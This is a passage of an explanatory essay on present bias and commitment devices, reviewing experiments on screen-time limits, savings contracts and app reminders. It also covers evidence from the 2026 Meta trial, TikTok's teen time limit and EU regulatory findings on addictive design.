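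Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people with stronger present bias want commitment more. Carrera and colleagues cite studies of saving and of data-entry work that found a positive link, as *Working over Time* did. But Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger studied grocery deliveries and found higher demand for commitment among people who were less likely to swap healthy food for unhealthy food when their groceries arrived. The results may differ partly because of how researchers measure present bias, since Reddinger's results suggest that studies that carry out only some of participants' choices understate it.

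### People who expect to resist

Commitment choices can be only weakly linked to present bias without being mistakes. Some people may want to remove an option they expect to resist, as in the temptation model.

Toussaert looked for such people in the laboratory. Participants earned money by paying attention during a tedious task, and could give up some of the earnings to read a sensational story that someone else in the room had written about their own life. Before the task, they ranked three situations: having no access to the story, choosing whether to read it, and having to read it.

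Between 23 and 36 percent of participants, depending on how strictly Toussaert classified the answers, ranked having no access to the story first, having a choice second, and having to read it last. Nearly all of them predicted that they would resist, and when given the choice, only one read the story, compared with more than 20 percent of the other participants. Only 2.5 percent had the ranking that standard present bias predicts, in which having a choice is no better than having to read the story because the person expects to give in.

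Participants who had the choice also did worse at the task on average, including those who never opened the story. This fits the idea that resisting takes effort, although Toussaert treats the evidence as only suggestive. The experiment may understate ordinary present bias, since a stranger's story is less tempting than a feed someone checks every evening.

Later studies have found similar behaviour with other temptations. In *Information and Temptation* (2023), almost half of participants had preferences implying that they were tempted by information they did not want. Few of them made inconsistent choices, but for the rest the cost of self-control was economically significant. In *Giving as a Self-Control Problem*, Figueroa, Mol and colleagues (2025) let 1,400 people watch or avoid a video before deciding how much to give to charity. An emotional video increased donations, but people avoided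 it more often than unemotional ones. The researchers see this as evidence of sophisticated commitment, meaning that some people foresaw how the video would affect them and avoided it.

People may also commit in order to motivate themselves. In *Conquering the inner couch potato*, participants could commit in advance to a larger reward that required effort or waiting. A model in which people commit to increase their motivation fitted these choices better than one in which they commit because they expect their willpower to fail. People who committed often in the effort task also tended to do so in the waiting task, which would be unlikely if the choices were random.

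None of these motives explains why gym members would commit to both more and fewer visits. Carrera and colleagues also report that in a later field study by Toussaert, only a third of participants made choices fully consistent with any model of time inconsistency or of self-control that takes effort. People therefore probably take up commitment devices both by mistake and to avoid the effort of resisting temptation, in proportions that differ between settings.

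### Paying to remove YouTube videos

People who commit by mistake may buy more commitment than they need. Ek and Samahita (2022), in *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, tested this with 409 people in the United States, who copied rows of blurry Greek letters for 50 cents a row. Participants first worked for 15 minutes without distractions, then had another 15 minutes in which YouTube videos from categories they liked would play in pop-up windows and appear below the task.

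Before the second session, participants could offer up to $1 to have the videos removed. A higher offer made removal more likely but never certain, so the researchers could still observe most of the people who wanted the videos removed working with them available. About 40 percent of participants offered money, and their average offer was 27 cents. Of the 383 people who worked with the videos available, 16 percent clicked on one.

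Only one of the two sessions, chosen at random, counted for pay, so each row a person failed to complete because of the videos cost them 25 cents on average. Someone who expected to lose two rows should have offered 50 cents, plus whatever they would pay to avoid the discomfort of resisting the videos. Ek and Samahita first compared each offer with the change in the person's output between the sessions, without accounting for discomfort.

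However, people also got faster with practice. The 26 participants whose videos were removed completed, on average, 2.65 more rows in the second session than in the first. Ek and Samahita therefore subtracted 2.65 rows from everyone else's second-session result. This adjustment, which was not in their original plan, reversed the main comparison.

| | Offered too much | Offered too little | Total loss from offering too much | Total loss from offering too little |
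|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the adjustment | 29% | 16% | $13.30 | $11.31 |
| After the adjustment | 19% | 48% | $6.42 | $30.75 |

Some adjustment for practice is clearly necessary, but this one relies on 26 people, who tended to make the highest offers. The 48 percent figure should also be read cautiously, because participants as a group offered roughly what the videos cost them. People who faced the videos improved by 2.44 rows, almost as much as those who did not, so the videos cost the average person only about 5 cents, while the average offer was 7.5 cents.

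Individual output also varies by chance, and anyone who offered nothing counts as having offered too little if they happened to do worse the second time. After the adjustment, 121 of the 247 people who offered nothing were counted this way, which is about the half that chance would produce if the videos had no effect.

Ek and Samahita (2023) conclude in the published version of *Too much commitment?* that undercommitment dominates and that pure noise in people's offers cannot explain this. Errors in the offers should indeed have raised the average offer, since nobody could offer less than zero. But noise in people's output could still have produced much of the apparent undercommitment.

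Ek and Samahita also tried to allow for discomfort by asking people afterwards whether the videos had been harder or easier to ignore than expected. On this measure, about 17 percent had offered too much and 24 percent too little. Those who offered too much expected the videos to slow them down more than others did, though they didn't expect to click on more of them, and then they did unusually well. Part of that contrast comes from how the group was defined, since people who did well in the second session were more likely to be counted as having offered too much.

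An earlier laboratory experiment by the same researchers, with 289 people in the Czech city of Brno, found mostly overcommitment. Participants could abandon a paid attention task to surf the internet, and 27 percent offered money to have that option removed. Only four of the 277 people who kept the option used it. When only lost earnings were counted, 22 percent had offered too much and about 6 percent too little. When discomfort was also counted, the figures were 15 and 7 percent.

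## What people do after a limit is set

If someone sets a limit because they expect to overuse an app, and the limit is strong enough, they should use the app less and want to keep the limit. Participants in *Digital Addiction* did roughly this. In other studies, people carried on as before, gradually weakened their settings, or broke their own rules. Such behaviour may mean that the limit was a mistake, or that the person was right to expect overuse but chose too weak a limit.

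### When a limit becomes an allowance

The marketing researchers Silverman, Srna and Etkin ran the main experiments on whether limits backfire. In early results that Etkin described, people who merely knew that a time limit existed spent longer online than people without one, according to Medical Xpress' *Want to spend less time online?* (2021).

Nesi's *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes a field study from a 2023 paper. Nearly 300 adults used TikTok for two days, set a daily limit with the app's tool, and then used TikTok for two more days. The lowest available limit was 40 minutes, and only the 29 percent who chose it benefited. Another 45 percent chose 60 minutes, although most of them had been using TikTok for much less than that.

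Many of these limits were therefore not binding, so they predictably failed to reduce use. The study also had no group without limits. The people who chose 40 minutes may have been the keenest to cut down and might have done so anyway.

The other experiments had control groups. More than 3,000 adults had five or six minutes to divide between something enjoyable, such as browsing Pinterest, and transcribing dull text for pay. Some, chosen at random, first set a limit on the enjoyable activity. When they reached the limit, a reminder appeared, but they could carry on. In nearly all the experiments, the limit either made no difference to the time people spent on the enjoyable activity or increased it, even though this cost them money. The result was the same whether the researchers suggested a limit or imposed one.

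Very low limits were the exception. In a final experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to choose a limit of 10 to 40 seconds, to choose one of 3 to 4 minutes, or to have none. People with the low limits spent less time on the enjoyable activity than people with none. Because the assignment was random, differences in motivation can't explain this result, though they might on TikTok. The latest version of the paper, *Can Time Limits Increase Time Spent?* (2024), covers eleven online experiments, one more than the version Nesi describes.

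Silverman and colleagues explain the increases as an effect of budgeting. Someone who sets aside $10 a month for coffee may feel free to spend all of it and end up spending more than they did without a budget. Similarly, a person who usually leaves TikTok after 35 minutes and sets a limit of 60 still has 25 minutes left when they reach their usual stopping point. Two results support this account. Participants with a limit felt free to spend more time on Pinterest, and this feeling partly explained why they spent more. In another experiment, people viewed extra time more favourably if it fell below their limit than if they had no limit.

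The budgeting account also explains why very low limits work, since an allowance of 15 seconds is less than most people would have taken. But part of the effect may come from the menu of limits the researchers offered. If a menu goes up to five minutes, participants may conclude that several minutes of browsing is normal. People who think of a limit unprompted would get no such hint, though the menus in apps might give one.

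In one experiment, limits increased the average time participants spent on the enjoyable activity, but only 8 percent thought that their limit had done so. Another 51 percent thought that it had reduced their time, and 40 percent thought that it had made no difference. Some of the 51 percent may have been right about themselves, since the increase is an average. But people who think a limit is working will keep it, and might pay for it. Long use of a limit is therefore weak evidence that it helps, unless someone also measures the time spent.

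*Digital Addiction* probably had a different result because most of its limits were binding and, as Allcott and colleagues note, people usually could not override them immediately. The reminders in Silverman and colleagues' experiments never stopped anyone, and many of the TikTok limits were too high to matter. Galvan and Newman also concluded that TikTok's own reminders and limits may lead some people to spend more time online, according to the University of Mississippi's *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (2025).

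Spending more time on a screen after setting a limit is not always a loss. Someone who used to feel guilty about every minute may treat the limit as an allowance and enjoy the extra time. This use of a limit has little to do with present bias.

### Settings that weaken over time

HabitLab is a tool for reducing time spent on websites through interventions of varying difficulty. *Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2021) analysed the logs of more than 8,000 users, who could choose how demanding an intervention they wanted and when HabitLab should ask them again. Users usually began with demanding interventions and drifted towards easier ones. By their 200th choice, 73 percent of long-term users chose no intervention.

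The most common choice was no intervention for now, with the question asked again on the next visit. Users could have saved that preference and avoided the question, so Kovacs and colleagues infer that many of them expected to return to a harder setting almost immediately.

Present bias with some naivete produces this pattern. Suppose an intervention causes 3 units of annoyance during a visit and prevents 4 units of tiredness later, and that β is 0.5. The person declines it now, because half of 4 is less than 3. They want it on the next visit, because both the annoyance and the tiredness from that visit are still in the future. If their β̂ is 0.9, they also expect to accept it then, because 0.9 times 4 is more than 3. So they ask HabitLab to check again next time, and then decline for the same reason.

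A sophisticated person would foresee that they would refuse again, so being asked again would not help them. They would either save the easy setting or look for a way to lock in a hard one in advance.

The drift towards easier settings is weaker evidence of naivete, because people may learn that a demanding intervention is more trouble than it is worth. An intervention can also stop working. In *Rotating Online Behavior Change Interventions Increases Effectiveness But Also Increases Attrition*, an earlier study of HabitLab, Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2018) noted that people begin to ignore an intervention that never changes. Someone who noticed this would have good reason to switch the intervention off, but not to keep postponing the decision.

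People may postpone saving a setting for reasons other than naivete. A sophisticated user might want the question as a mild reminder, because it interrupts the visit. Some users may want to keep the choice open for days when they are especially distracted, in which case we would expect them to choose a harder setting at least occasionally. Others may tap whatever feels least final. The logs record choices but not forecasts, so researchers would have to ask people what they expect to choose next time and compare the answers with what they do. If naivete is the main cause, showing people their last twenty answers should persuade many of them to save a setting.

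### When the planned time runs out

HabitLab's users chose their own settings. In *Disrupting Social Media Habits*, the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority (2025) randomly assigned 269 adolescents aged 13 to 17 to different interventions. A version of the app One Sec recorded their social media use for two weeks without intervening, then intervened for four weeks.

Whenever they opened a social media app, people in one group had to set a planned time on a slider that started at 1 minute and went up to 45. When the time ran out, they could close the app or complete a small task, such as tracing a pattern, and then set a new time. A second group had to wait six seconds before deciding whether to go on. Every fifth time they opened an app, people in a third group answered questions about why they wanted to use it and how they felt.

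Daily use fell by 31 percent in the group that stated a planned time and by 36 percent in the group that waited. For someone who spends three hours a day on social media, that would be 56 and 65 fewer minutes a day. These are changes from each group's baseline, because every group received some intervention. Use changed only slightly in the group that answered questions, so the season or being observed probably explains little of the larger falls.

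Waiting did at least as well as planning in this trial, so there is little reason to credit the plan itself. The slider also appeared before people could use the app, and most of its effect seems to have come then. Participants in the planning group saw the slider 97,742 times and closed the app 22,010 times without going further. They ran out of planned time only 7,675 times and closed the app on 3,339 of those occasions. About 87 percent of the closures after a prompt therefore happened before the session began.

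On average, participants used just 27 percent of the time they had planned, or five to six minutes of a 20-minute allowance. Few people seem to have used up their allowance, which is not what the budgeting account would suggest. But the average counts a ten-second visit as much as a long one. Planned time ran out in only about a tenth of sessions, yet those sessions may account for a large share of total minutes, and budgeting could still matter in them.

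When their planned time ran out, participants closed the app in 43.5 percent of cases and continued in the other 56.5 percent. The authority notes that they were much more likely to close the app at this point than at the start of a session, when the figure was 22.5 percent. But by then they had had the time they wanted, and some must have been about to leave anyway. To measure the effect of the reminder, researchers would need to leave it out of some sessions at random. The 56.5 percent is equally hard to interpret, because the trial did not record why people continued. A friend may have just replied, or the plan may have been a careless guess.

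The planning intervention reduced use by 36 percent among participants who reported low self-control and by 25 percent among those who reported high self-control, as one would expect if planning helps people with self-control problems. The effect of waiting did not clearly differ between the two groups, although waiting reduced use slightly more overall than planning did.

It is uncertain whether the adolescents were better off. Their satisfaction with social media did not fall, which suggests that the lost minutes were worth little to them. The time between their last use at night and their first use in the morning grew by about 15 minutes in both the planning and waiting groups. But neither group reported greater well-being or more control over their use, and only the waiting group felt they overused social media less.

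### Contracts that are too weak to work

With a few seconds of effort, a teenager can carry on after a planned time runs out. In the savings experiment in John's *When Commitment Fails*, breaking a plan cost about a day's wage or more, and most people still broke theirs.

John worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered a new account to a randomly chosen half of a sample of 913 people. Clients set their own savings goal and deposit schedule, and chose a penalty subject to a minimum. Anyone who fell three deposits behind lost the penalty to charity. Of the 114 people who opened an account, 63 (55 percent) defaulted, and 35 of those made no deposit after the first.

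John considers it more likely that many clients defaulted early because they had chosen the wrong contract than because of emergencies. About 80 percent had picked the smallest penalty the bank allowed. If emergencies were the cause, the defaults should have been spread over the following months, but 31 percent of clients stopped immediately after opening the account. In a later survey, people reported emergencies at a rate of about 3 percent a week.

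John's model shows how people can choose a penalty too small to make them save. Suppose that saving $60 now will bring a benefit worth $100 later. Someone with a β of 0.4 values the benefit at $40 when the time comes to save, so they need a penalty of at least $20 to make them do it. If they believe their β is 0.5, they expect to value the benefit at $50 and think a penalty of $10 will be enough. They choose $10, since a larger penalty would cost them more if an emergency prevented them from saving. When the time comes, they prefer losing the $10 to saving.

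Judged in advance, with β set to 1, this person gains nothing with no penalty, loses $10 with a $10 penalty, and gains $40 with a $20 penalty. A penalty that is slightly too small is therefore worse than none, like a soft limit that is too easy to dismiss. In this model, people choose the smallest penalty they believe will work, so even slight naivete turns a helpful contract into a harmful one.

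Fully sophisticated people should choose a penalty that works, or refuse the contract if the risk of an emergency makes such a penalty too expensive. John's data fit this prediction. Present-biased people who reported little temptation were the most likely to open an account and then default. Those who reported more temptation tended not to open one, and chose higher penalties if they did.

The evidence for John's explanation is suggestive but not firm, because only 114 people opened accounts and John measured temptation by asking how people would divide hypothetical restaurant vouchers between two years. Nearly all the participants were women, and family disagreements also mattered, as clients with less say over the household budget were more likely to default.

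Despite the defaults, the offer raised average savings at the bank by 429 pesos (about $10), compared with average savings of 27 pesos in the control group. The successful clients produced a large average gain, while 31 defaulters lost everything they had put in. When the bank later invited clients to order the account again, 71 percent of defaulters and 35 percent of successful clients declined. Many defaulters seem to have learned that the contract did not suit them, though some successful clients may have declined because they had nothing further to save for.

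Other commitments have had equally mixed results. John's review of earlier studies includes a Philippine savings account in which only 10 percent of those who chose a target amount reached it within a year. In a study of smokers who staked their own savings on quitting, 34 percent passed a nicotine test. By contrast, data-entry workers who chose contracts with output targets met the targets 97 percent of the time. They had set cautious targets and would have lost half a day's earnings if they missed one.

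Someone who makes the same mistake with a dismissible screen-time limit loses no money, but they may stop looking for something stronger because they believe they have dealt with the problem. Lowering the limit from 60 minutes to 20 would not necessarily help, since the message would appear sooner but be just as easy to dismiss.

### Caps that somebody else chose

John's clients at least wanted to save, whereas Bradley and colleagues chose the limits for participants in four experiments forthcoming in *Clinical Psychological Science*. They wanted to replicate a 2018 study in which students who restricted their social media use became less lonely.

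The first three experiments recruited 644 iPhone users under 30 who had been averaging nearly three hours a day on social media. The researchers asked some of them, chosen at random, to limit their use for three weeks, usually to 30 minutes a day. Of the 346 who were asked and later supplied data, only 10 percent stayed below 30 minutes a day in even one week, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*.

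In the fourth experiment, with 229 people, the researchers raised the cap to 60 minutes and sent daily reminders. More than half of those with a cap exceeded it on all 21 days, and only two kept to it every day. The group with a cap reduced their use somewhat, but not by enough to distinguish them from the control group. None of the four experiments found a meaningful improvement in well-being, but use changed too little to show whether a large reduction would help.

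Howard, the senior author, sees no reason to expect young adults to keep to a limit unless they are especially motivated to change. People who volunteer for a break can cut their use much further. Michigan Public (2025) reported that participants in a one-week social media detox went from about two hours a day to about 30 minutes. They had chosen to take part, and the study had no random assignment, according to Powers Health's *One week less on social media linked to better mental health* (2025). Distress may also motivate people. Dolan's *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* (2026) describes a study in which a one-hour cap reduced loneliness among young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety.

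People in these studies may have kept some limits and broken others because the limits differed in strictness and enforcement, not because of who chose them. Bradley and colleagues asked people to give up about five-sixths of their social media use and relied on their willpower. The limits that people set for themselves in *Digital Addiction* required much smaller cuts, and the app closed when the time ran out. When Marotta and Acquisti imposed limits with blocking software, the limits worked even though the workers had not chosen them. To isolate the effect of choice, researchers would have to let some people choose their limits and assign the same limits to similar people, with the same enforcement for both groups.

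An assigned cap is also not the student's own choice, so exceeding it is not evidence of present bias in the way that exceeding a self-imposed limit can be. If a student never wanted to stop at 30 minutes, going on for three hours shows only that they did not follow the researchers' request.

### Why people override their own limits

People might override a limit they chose for at least four reasons. In the earlier example, a person sets a 30-minute limit on Shorts at breakfast and dismisses it at eleven that night.

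People who dismiss a screen-time limit may have given in to temptation, as the present-bias model assumes. Their situation may also have changed since they set the limit. Perhaps they are ill and can't sleep, or a friend has sent them a series of videos to discuss. They may have chosen the limit badly, guessing at 30 minutes and later finding that an hour suits them. Or they may never have meant the limit to bind. Someone who wants to know when half an hour has passed can set a limit as a reminder and dismiss it without changing their mind.

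All four leave the same record of a dismissed message and forty more minutes of use. Peña-Albert et al. (2026) recommend that tools for digital self-control respond to people's behaviour in the app instead of relying only on what they say they want. That is sensible if there is a long record to examine, but a single override reveals very little. More information about the same person would help, as the table shows for someone with a dismissible limit.

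| Reason for overriding | What they expected at breakfast | When they override | What they do with the limit on later mornings | Effect of a short wait before more time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | To stop at the limit | On most evenings, with or without a special reason | Keep it or look for a stricter one | Often stops them |
| Changed situation | To stop on a normal evening | On unusual evenings | Keep it | Seldom stops them |
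| Badly chosen limit | To stop at the limit | On most evenings | Raise or remove it | Seldom stops them |
| Never meant to bind | To carry on if they felt like it | Whenever they want more time | Keep it, but refuse a stricter one | Annoys them |

The first row describes someone who is at least partly naive and so expected to stop. The forecast therefore helps to distinguish temptation from a limit that was only a reminder, but not from a badly chosen limit, since someone who chose a bad limit also expected to stop. To tell those two apart, researchers need to see what the person does with the limit later, when they are not using the app. Raising it at breakfast suggests that it was too low, whereas doing so at eleven at night could just be another way of giving in. Even the breakfast choice can mislead, because someone who has failed every evening for a month may remove a good limit out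 of discouragement.

Present bias can also distort people's answers when they are asked the next morning whether they regret the extra time, because by then the pleasure is over and they are feeling the tiredness. Suppose an extra forty minutes brought someone 10 units of pleasure and 8 of tiredness. They would have approved of the extra time in advance, yet may regret it the next morning. A better question is whether they want to be able to carry on in the same circumstances next week, because the pleasure and the tiredness are both still in the future when they answer.

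A short wait is informative because temptation may fade during it, while a good reason to continue remains. The Danish adolescents closed the app after their six-second wait 28 percent of the time. They could not close it sooner, so they were not just avoiding the wait. But a wait can also put off someone with a good but minor reason to continue. The randomised snooze delays in *Digital Addiction* could show how quickly the wish for more time fades, but not whether the people who gave up were glad they did.

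None of the studies in this section collected everything in the table. John came closest, with data on emergencies, temptation and whether clients wanted the same contract again. For screen time, researchers could, with users' consent, make a dismissible limit impossible to lift on randomly chosen evenings. They could record each attempt to override it and ask a few days later how much the person would pay to have the limit enforced, or not enforced, on a similar evening. People who have realised that they were giving in to temptation should be willing to pay for enforcement. People who had a good reason to continue, whose limit was unsuitable or who needed only a reminder should be willing to pay to avoid it.

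## Use of the time-limit tools built into phones and platforms

When Instagram gave teenagers an optional reminder to take a break, at most a few percent used it. In *Digital Addiction*, 89 percent of the adults with access to limits set a binding one at some point, and 78 percent still had one in the last three weeks. The gap is so wide that at least one of the two results must be a poor measure of how many people want a limit.

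The Instagram figures became public in August 2026, when Instagram's owner, Meta, went on trial in federal court in Oakland, California. Four states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to hook young users and of misleading the public about the dangers. The Take a Break reminder mattered mainly to the second accusation, because Meta had promoted it with a high retention figure but had never disclosed how few teenagers turned it on.

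### What the trial revealed about Take a Break

Instagram's Take a Break feature prompts users to pause for ten minutes once a session passes a set length. At its launch in December 2021, users had to turn it on themselves and could dismiss the prompt with a tap. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote in a blog post that month that more than 90 percent of the teenagers who turned it on in early tests had kept it on, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

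George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist who worked on Instagram's mental wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023, gave the jury a very different number. One of his first tasks was to measure how many teenagers used the tool. His team found that fewer than 0.165 percent of teenage users had turned it on and then taken the break, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*. A later review put the share at 0.2 percent.

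The states also produced an internal document showing that 1.8 percent of teenagers used the feature "at one point", according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). Mosseri accepted that use was in the low single digits until September 2024, when Instagram turned the reminder on by default for teenagers. These figures, and a later one about the defaults, come from Meta's own data.

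| Figure | Date | Group | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 90% | Early tests, published December 2021 | Teenagers who had turned the reminder on | Keeping it on |
| Under 0.165% | Measured by Volichenko's team, 2022 or early 2023 | Teenage users | Turning it on and then taking the break |
| 0.2% | A later review | Teenage users | The same |
| 1.8% | Undated internal document | Teenagers | Using the feature |
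| Low single digits | Before September 2024 | Teenagers | Using the feature |
| 97% | Published in 2025 | Users aged 13 to 15 | Keeping a set of default protections, including the reminder |

The 1.8 percent is about nine times the 0.2 percent, probably because the two figures measure different things. Someone can have the reminder on without taking a break. They may ignore the prompt or, as Meta's lawyer pointed out, open Instagram many times a day without staying long enough to trigger it. Short visits are common, at least among the adolescents in the Danish trial, who typically used five or six minutes of a 20-minute allowance.

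The trial ended on 26 August, eight days after it began. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to change its apps for teenagers, and the judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Because there was no verdict, the trial did not settle whether publishing the 90 percent without the take-up figure misled anyone.

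### How both claims can be true

Meta's published figure of 90 percent is the share of teenagers who keep the reminder after turning it on. The 1.8 percent in the internal document is the share of all teenagers on Instagram who turn it on. At those rates, out of 100,000 teenagers on Instagram, 1,800 would turn the reminder on and 1,620 would keep it.

The 90 percent retention rate doesn't measure how many teenagers want the reminder. It would be the same if ten had turned it on and nine had kept it, or if 50,000 had turned it on and 45,000 had kept it. The people who turn it on are also likely to be the ones who expect to like it, so we can't assume that 90 percent of the other 98,200 would keep it if they had it.

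High retention is not good evidence that the tool works, even for those who keep it. If 0.2 percent of the 100,000 turn the reminder on and take the break, that is 200 people, so at least 1,420 of the 1,620 would be keeping a reminder they don't act on. The figures may come from different years, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how a reminder can have high retention and little use. Users can dismiss the prompt with a tap, so keeping it takes almost no effort.

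Meta's lawyer pointed out that Volichenko's 0.2 percent still meant hundreds of thousands of teenagers, and Volichenko agreed. If 200,000 teenagers taking breaks were 0.2 percent of the total, there would be 100 million teenage users. Helping 200,000 people may be worthwhile, but parents who read only the 90 percent figure could easily have concluded that most teenagers on Instagram had a working reminder.

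### Why so few teenagers turned it on

Mosseri's explanation was that "Most teens didn't want it". Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the jury that the tool was "designed to fail". In his experience, very few people bother to turn on a setting, and those who did could swipe the reminder away. He compared it to an airbag that drivers have to switch on every time they drive, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*.

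Another possible explanation, from the theory of present bias, is that naive users do not look for a limit because they do not expect to need one.

Take-up alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, or even between naive teenagers and sophisticated ones, since sophisticated teenagers also have no use for a reminder they can dismiss.

A better test came in 2024, when Instagram introduced Teen Accounts for users under 18, with Take a Break and other protections on by default. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to turn them off. According to Digital Watch's *Meta rolls out restricted teen accounts across platforms*, Meta reported in 2025 that 97 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the defaults, which include a reminder to leave after an hour and a quiet mode at night.

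If Mosseri meant that most teenagers disliked the reminder, we might expect many of them to have removed it, and few did. But those who disliked it may have kept it because dismissing a message is much easier than asking a parent for permission to turn it off, so the 97 percent retention rate does not rule out this reading. The rate among 16- and 17-year-olds, who did not need permission, would be more informative, but Meta's figure excludes them. If Mosseri meant only that most teenagers did not care about the reminder, that would explain both the low take-up and the high retention, but it would give no reason to think that they didn't need one.

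The change strongly supports Béjar's point about settings. The share of teenagers with the reminder on rose from a few percent to nearly all, at least among the younger ones, without their having to want it first. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, testified that the company knew fewer people would use the tool if it was not on by default. Volichenko's team had asked for it to be on automatically for younger teenagers, but did not get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, in testimony quoted in Ortutay's *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* (2026). Those metrics were how long and how often people used Meta's products.

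That refusal fits less well with Béjar's other point, that the reminder was too easy to dismiss. If everyone had swiped it away, making it a default would hardly have reduced use of Instagram. Volichenko described a lot of fear inside the company that opt-out safety features would cause large declines in use, so some managers must have thought teenagers would respond to them. They may have been wrong, since Mosseri said the pop-ups "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". A proper test would compare teenagers' minutes on Instagram with and without the default.

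"Designed to fail" is also a claim about Meta's intentions, and the testimony on those is mixed. Volichenko said that when he raised the low take-up, he was told not to worry, because his team existed partly to protect the company in future lawsuits. But when Meta's lawyer asked whether the company's communication about the tool had been a sham, he answered that it was accurate and that the team had reached its goal, which he considered too modest. His evidence shows that Meta rejected, for commercial reasons, a version it expected more people to use, but it does not show that anyone built the tool to fail.

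The explanation based on naivete also passes the test, but the result doesn't favour it over the others. Naive people are indifferent to such a limit, so they would neither seek it nor remove it. But teenagers who never open the settings menu would also do neither, whatever they believe about themselves. To find out whether naivete is the obstacle, Instagram could ask teenagers to forecast their use, show them their actual use a week later and offer the reminder again. If naivete matters, take-up should rise most among those whose forecasts were too low.

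### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

TikTok's time limit for teenagers suggests that a default can reach nearly everyone and still have little effect. Since 2023, TikTok has set a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, but they can enter a passcode to continue when the time runs out.

In October 2024 Kentucky sued TikTok, and faulty redactions in the state's complaint exposed passages from internal company documents. National Public Radio reported that in TikTok's own tests, the time-limit prompt reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 to about 107 minutes a day. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." According to the complaint, TikTok judged the tool's success partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust. TikTok responded that the quotations were selective and that the documents were outdated and taken out of context.

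A fall of 1.5 minutes is about 1.4 percent, compared with 16 percent in *Digital Addiction*, where most people had to wait for extra time or could not get any. TikTok's average includes teenagers who never reached 60 minutes, but even if only half of the teenagers reached the prompt on a typical day, it cut their use by an average of only three minutes. This supports Béjar's view that an easily dismissed tool does little, although some teenagers who carried on may have had good reasons.

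The Oakland trial concerned only Meta and produced no comparable figures for Apple, Google or YouTube. The nearest evidence on the limits built into phones is Allcott and colleagues' finding that only about 5 percent of their sample already used an app to limit their phone use.

### How regulators have read the evidence

The states in the Oakland case treated the low take-up of Take a Break among teenagers as something parents had a right to know. They argued that families might have acted differently with that information. That argument does not depend on why teenagers left the reminder off.

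The European Commission instead considers whether a platform's tools reduce harm. It enforces the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. In February 2026 it preliminarily found TikTok in breach because of features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission said that TikTok's screen-time tools "do not seem to effectively reduce the risks" because users can easily dismiss them and they add little friction (quoted in Computer Weekly, *European Commission TikToks addictive design breaches EU law*).

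In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). According to DW, it considered Meta's time-management tools also easy to dismiss and thought parental controls demanded too much time, effort and technical knowledge. By then Instagram's reminder had been on by default for teenagers for almost two years. Under this approach, a platform cannot defend a weak tool by pointing out that 97 percent of users keep it.

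The small effect in TikTok's own tests supports the Commission's conclusion. So does its estimate, which McNeil (2026) reported in *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*, that 7 percent of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on the app. Those with accurate ages on their accounts must regularly continue past a 60-minute prompt. But the six-second wait in the Danish trial showed that a tool can still be useful even if users can get past it. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case if it relied on measured changes in use rather than on how easily users can dismiss a message.

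The February finding is still preliminary, and as of early November the Commission had announced no final decision on addictive design. TikTok called the finding "categorically false" and promised to challenge it by every available means, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can impose a fine of up to 6 percent of the global turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. Since February, the Commission has added two more preliminary findings, one in July about the privacy of children's accounts and one on 6 November about repeated exposure to harmful content (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

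The American states have gone further than the Commission so far, because their settlement requires Meta to replace a reminder with a hard limit. Users under 18 will have two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook combined, and only a parent can lift the limit, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta will also block their access to the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. by default. It had six months from 26 August to make the changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

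Meta's plan still includes reminders, which appear after every 15 minutes of continuous use and when a teenager's total for the day reaches 60 and 90 minutes (Meta, 2026). ABC News' *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026) reports that adults will be able to choose daily reminders and some other controls individually, but not the whole teenage package.

### Why experiments find so much more take-up

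Part of the gap between take-up in *Digital Addiction* and Volichenko's figure for Instagram comes from who is counted. About 3.3 million people saw an advertisement for the *Digital Addiction* study, and 1,933 completed it. If all 1,933 had received the limit tool and 89 percent had set a binding limit, about 1,720 people would have set one, or 0.05 percent of those who saw an advertisement. That share would be lower than Volichenko's figure.

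The comparison makes demand for limits in the experiment look too low, because the advertisements did not mention limits, so people who ignored them were not refusing one. But it shows that the rate of use depends heavily on who is counted. Instagram's rate is a share of all teenagers who use the app, including those who give it little thought, while the experiment's is a share of only those volunteers who stayed through every stage of recruitment.

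Participants in experiments also get more encouragement. *Digital Addiction*, for example, used surveys to guide people through setting limits. Even a simple request to download Pocket Points raised its use by about 25 percentage points.

Without such guidance, the small effort of setting a limit can stop people who want one. For example, the partly naive person described earlier, with a β of 0.5 and a β̂ of 0.75, thinks a hard 2-hour limit is worth 0.125 units an evening. Suppose that finding the setting and choosing a limit takes 0.2 units of effort.

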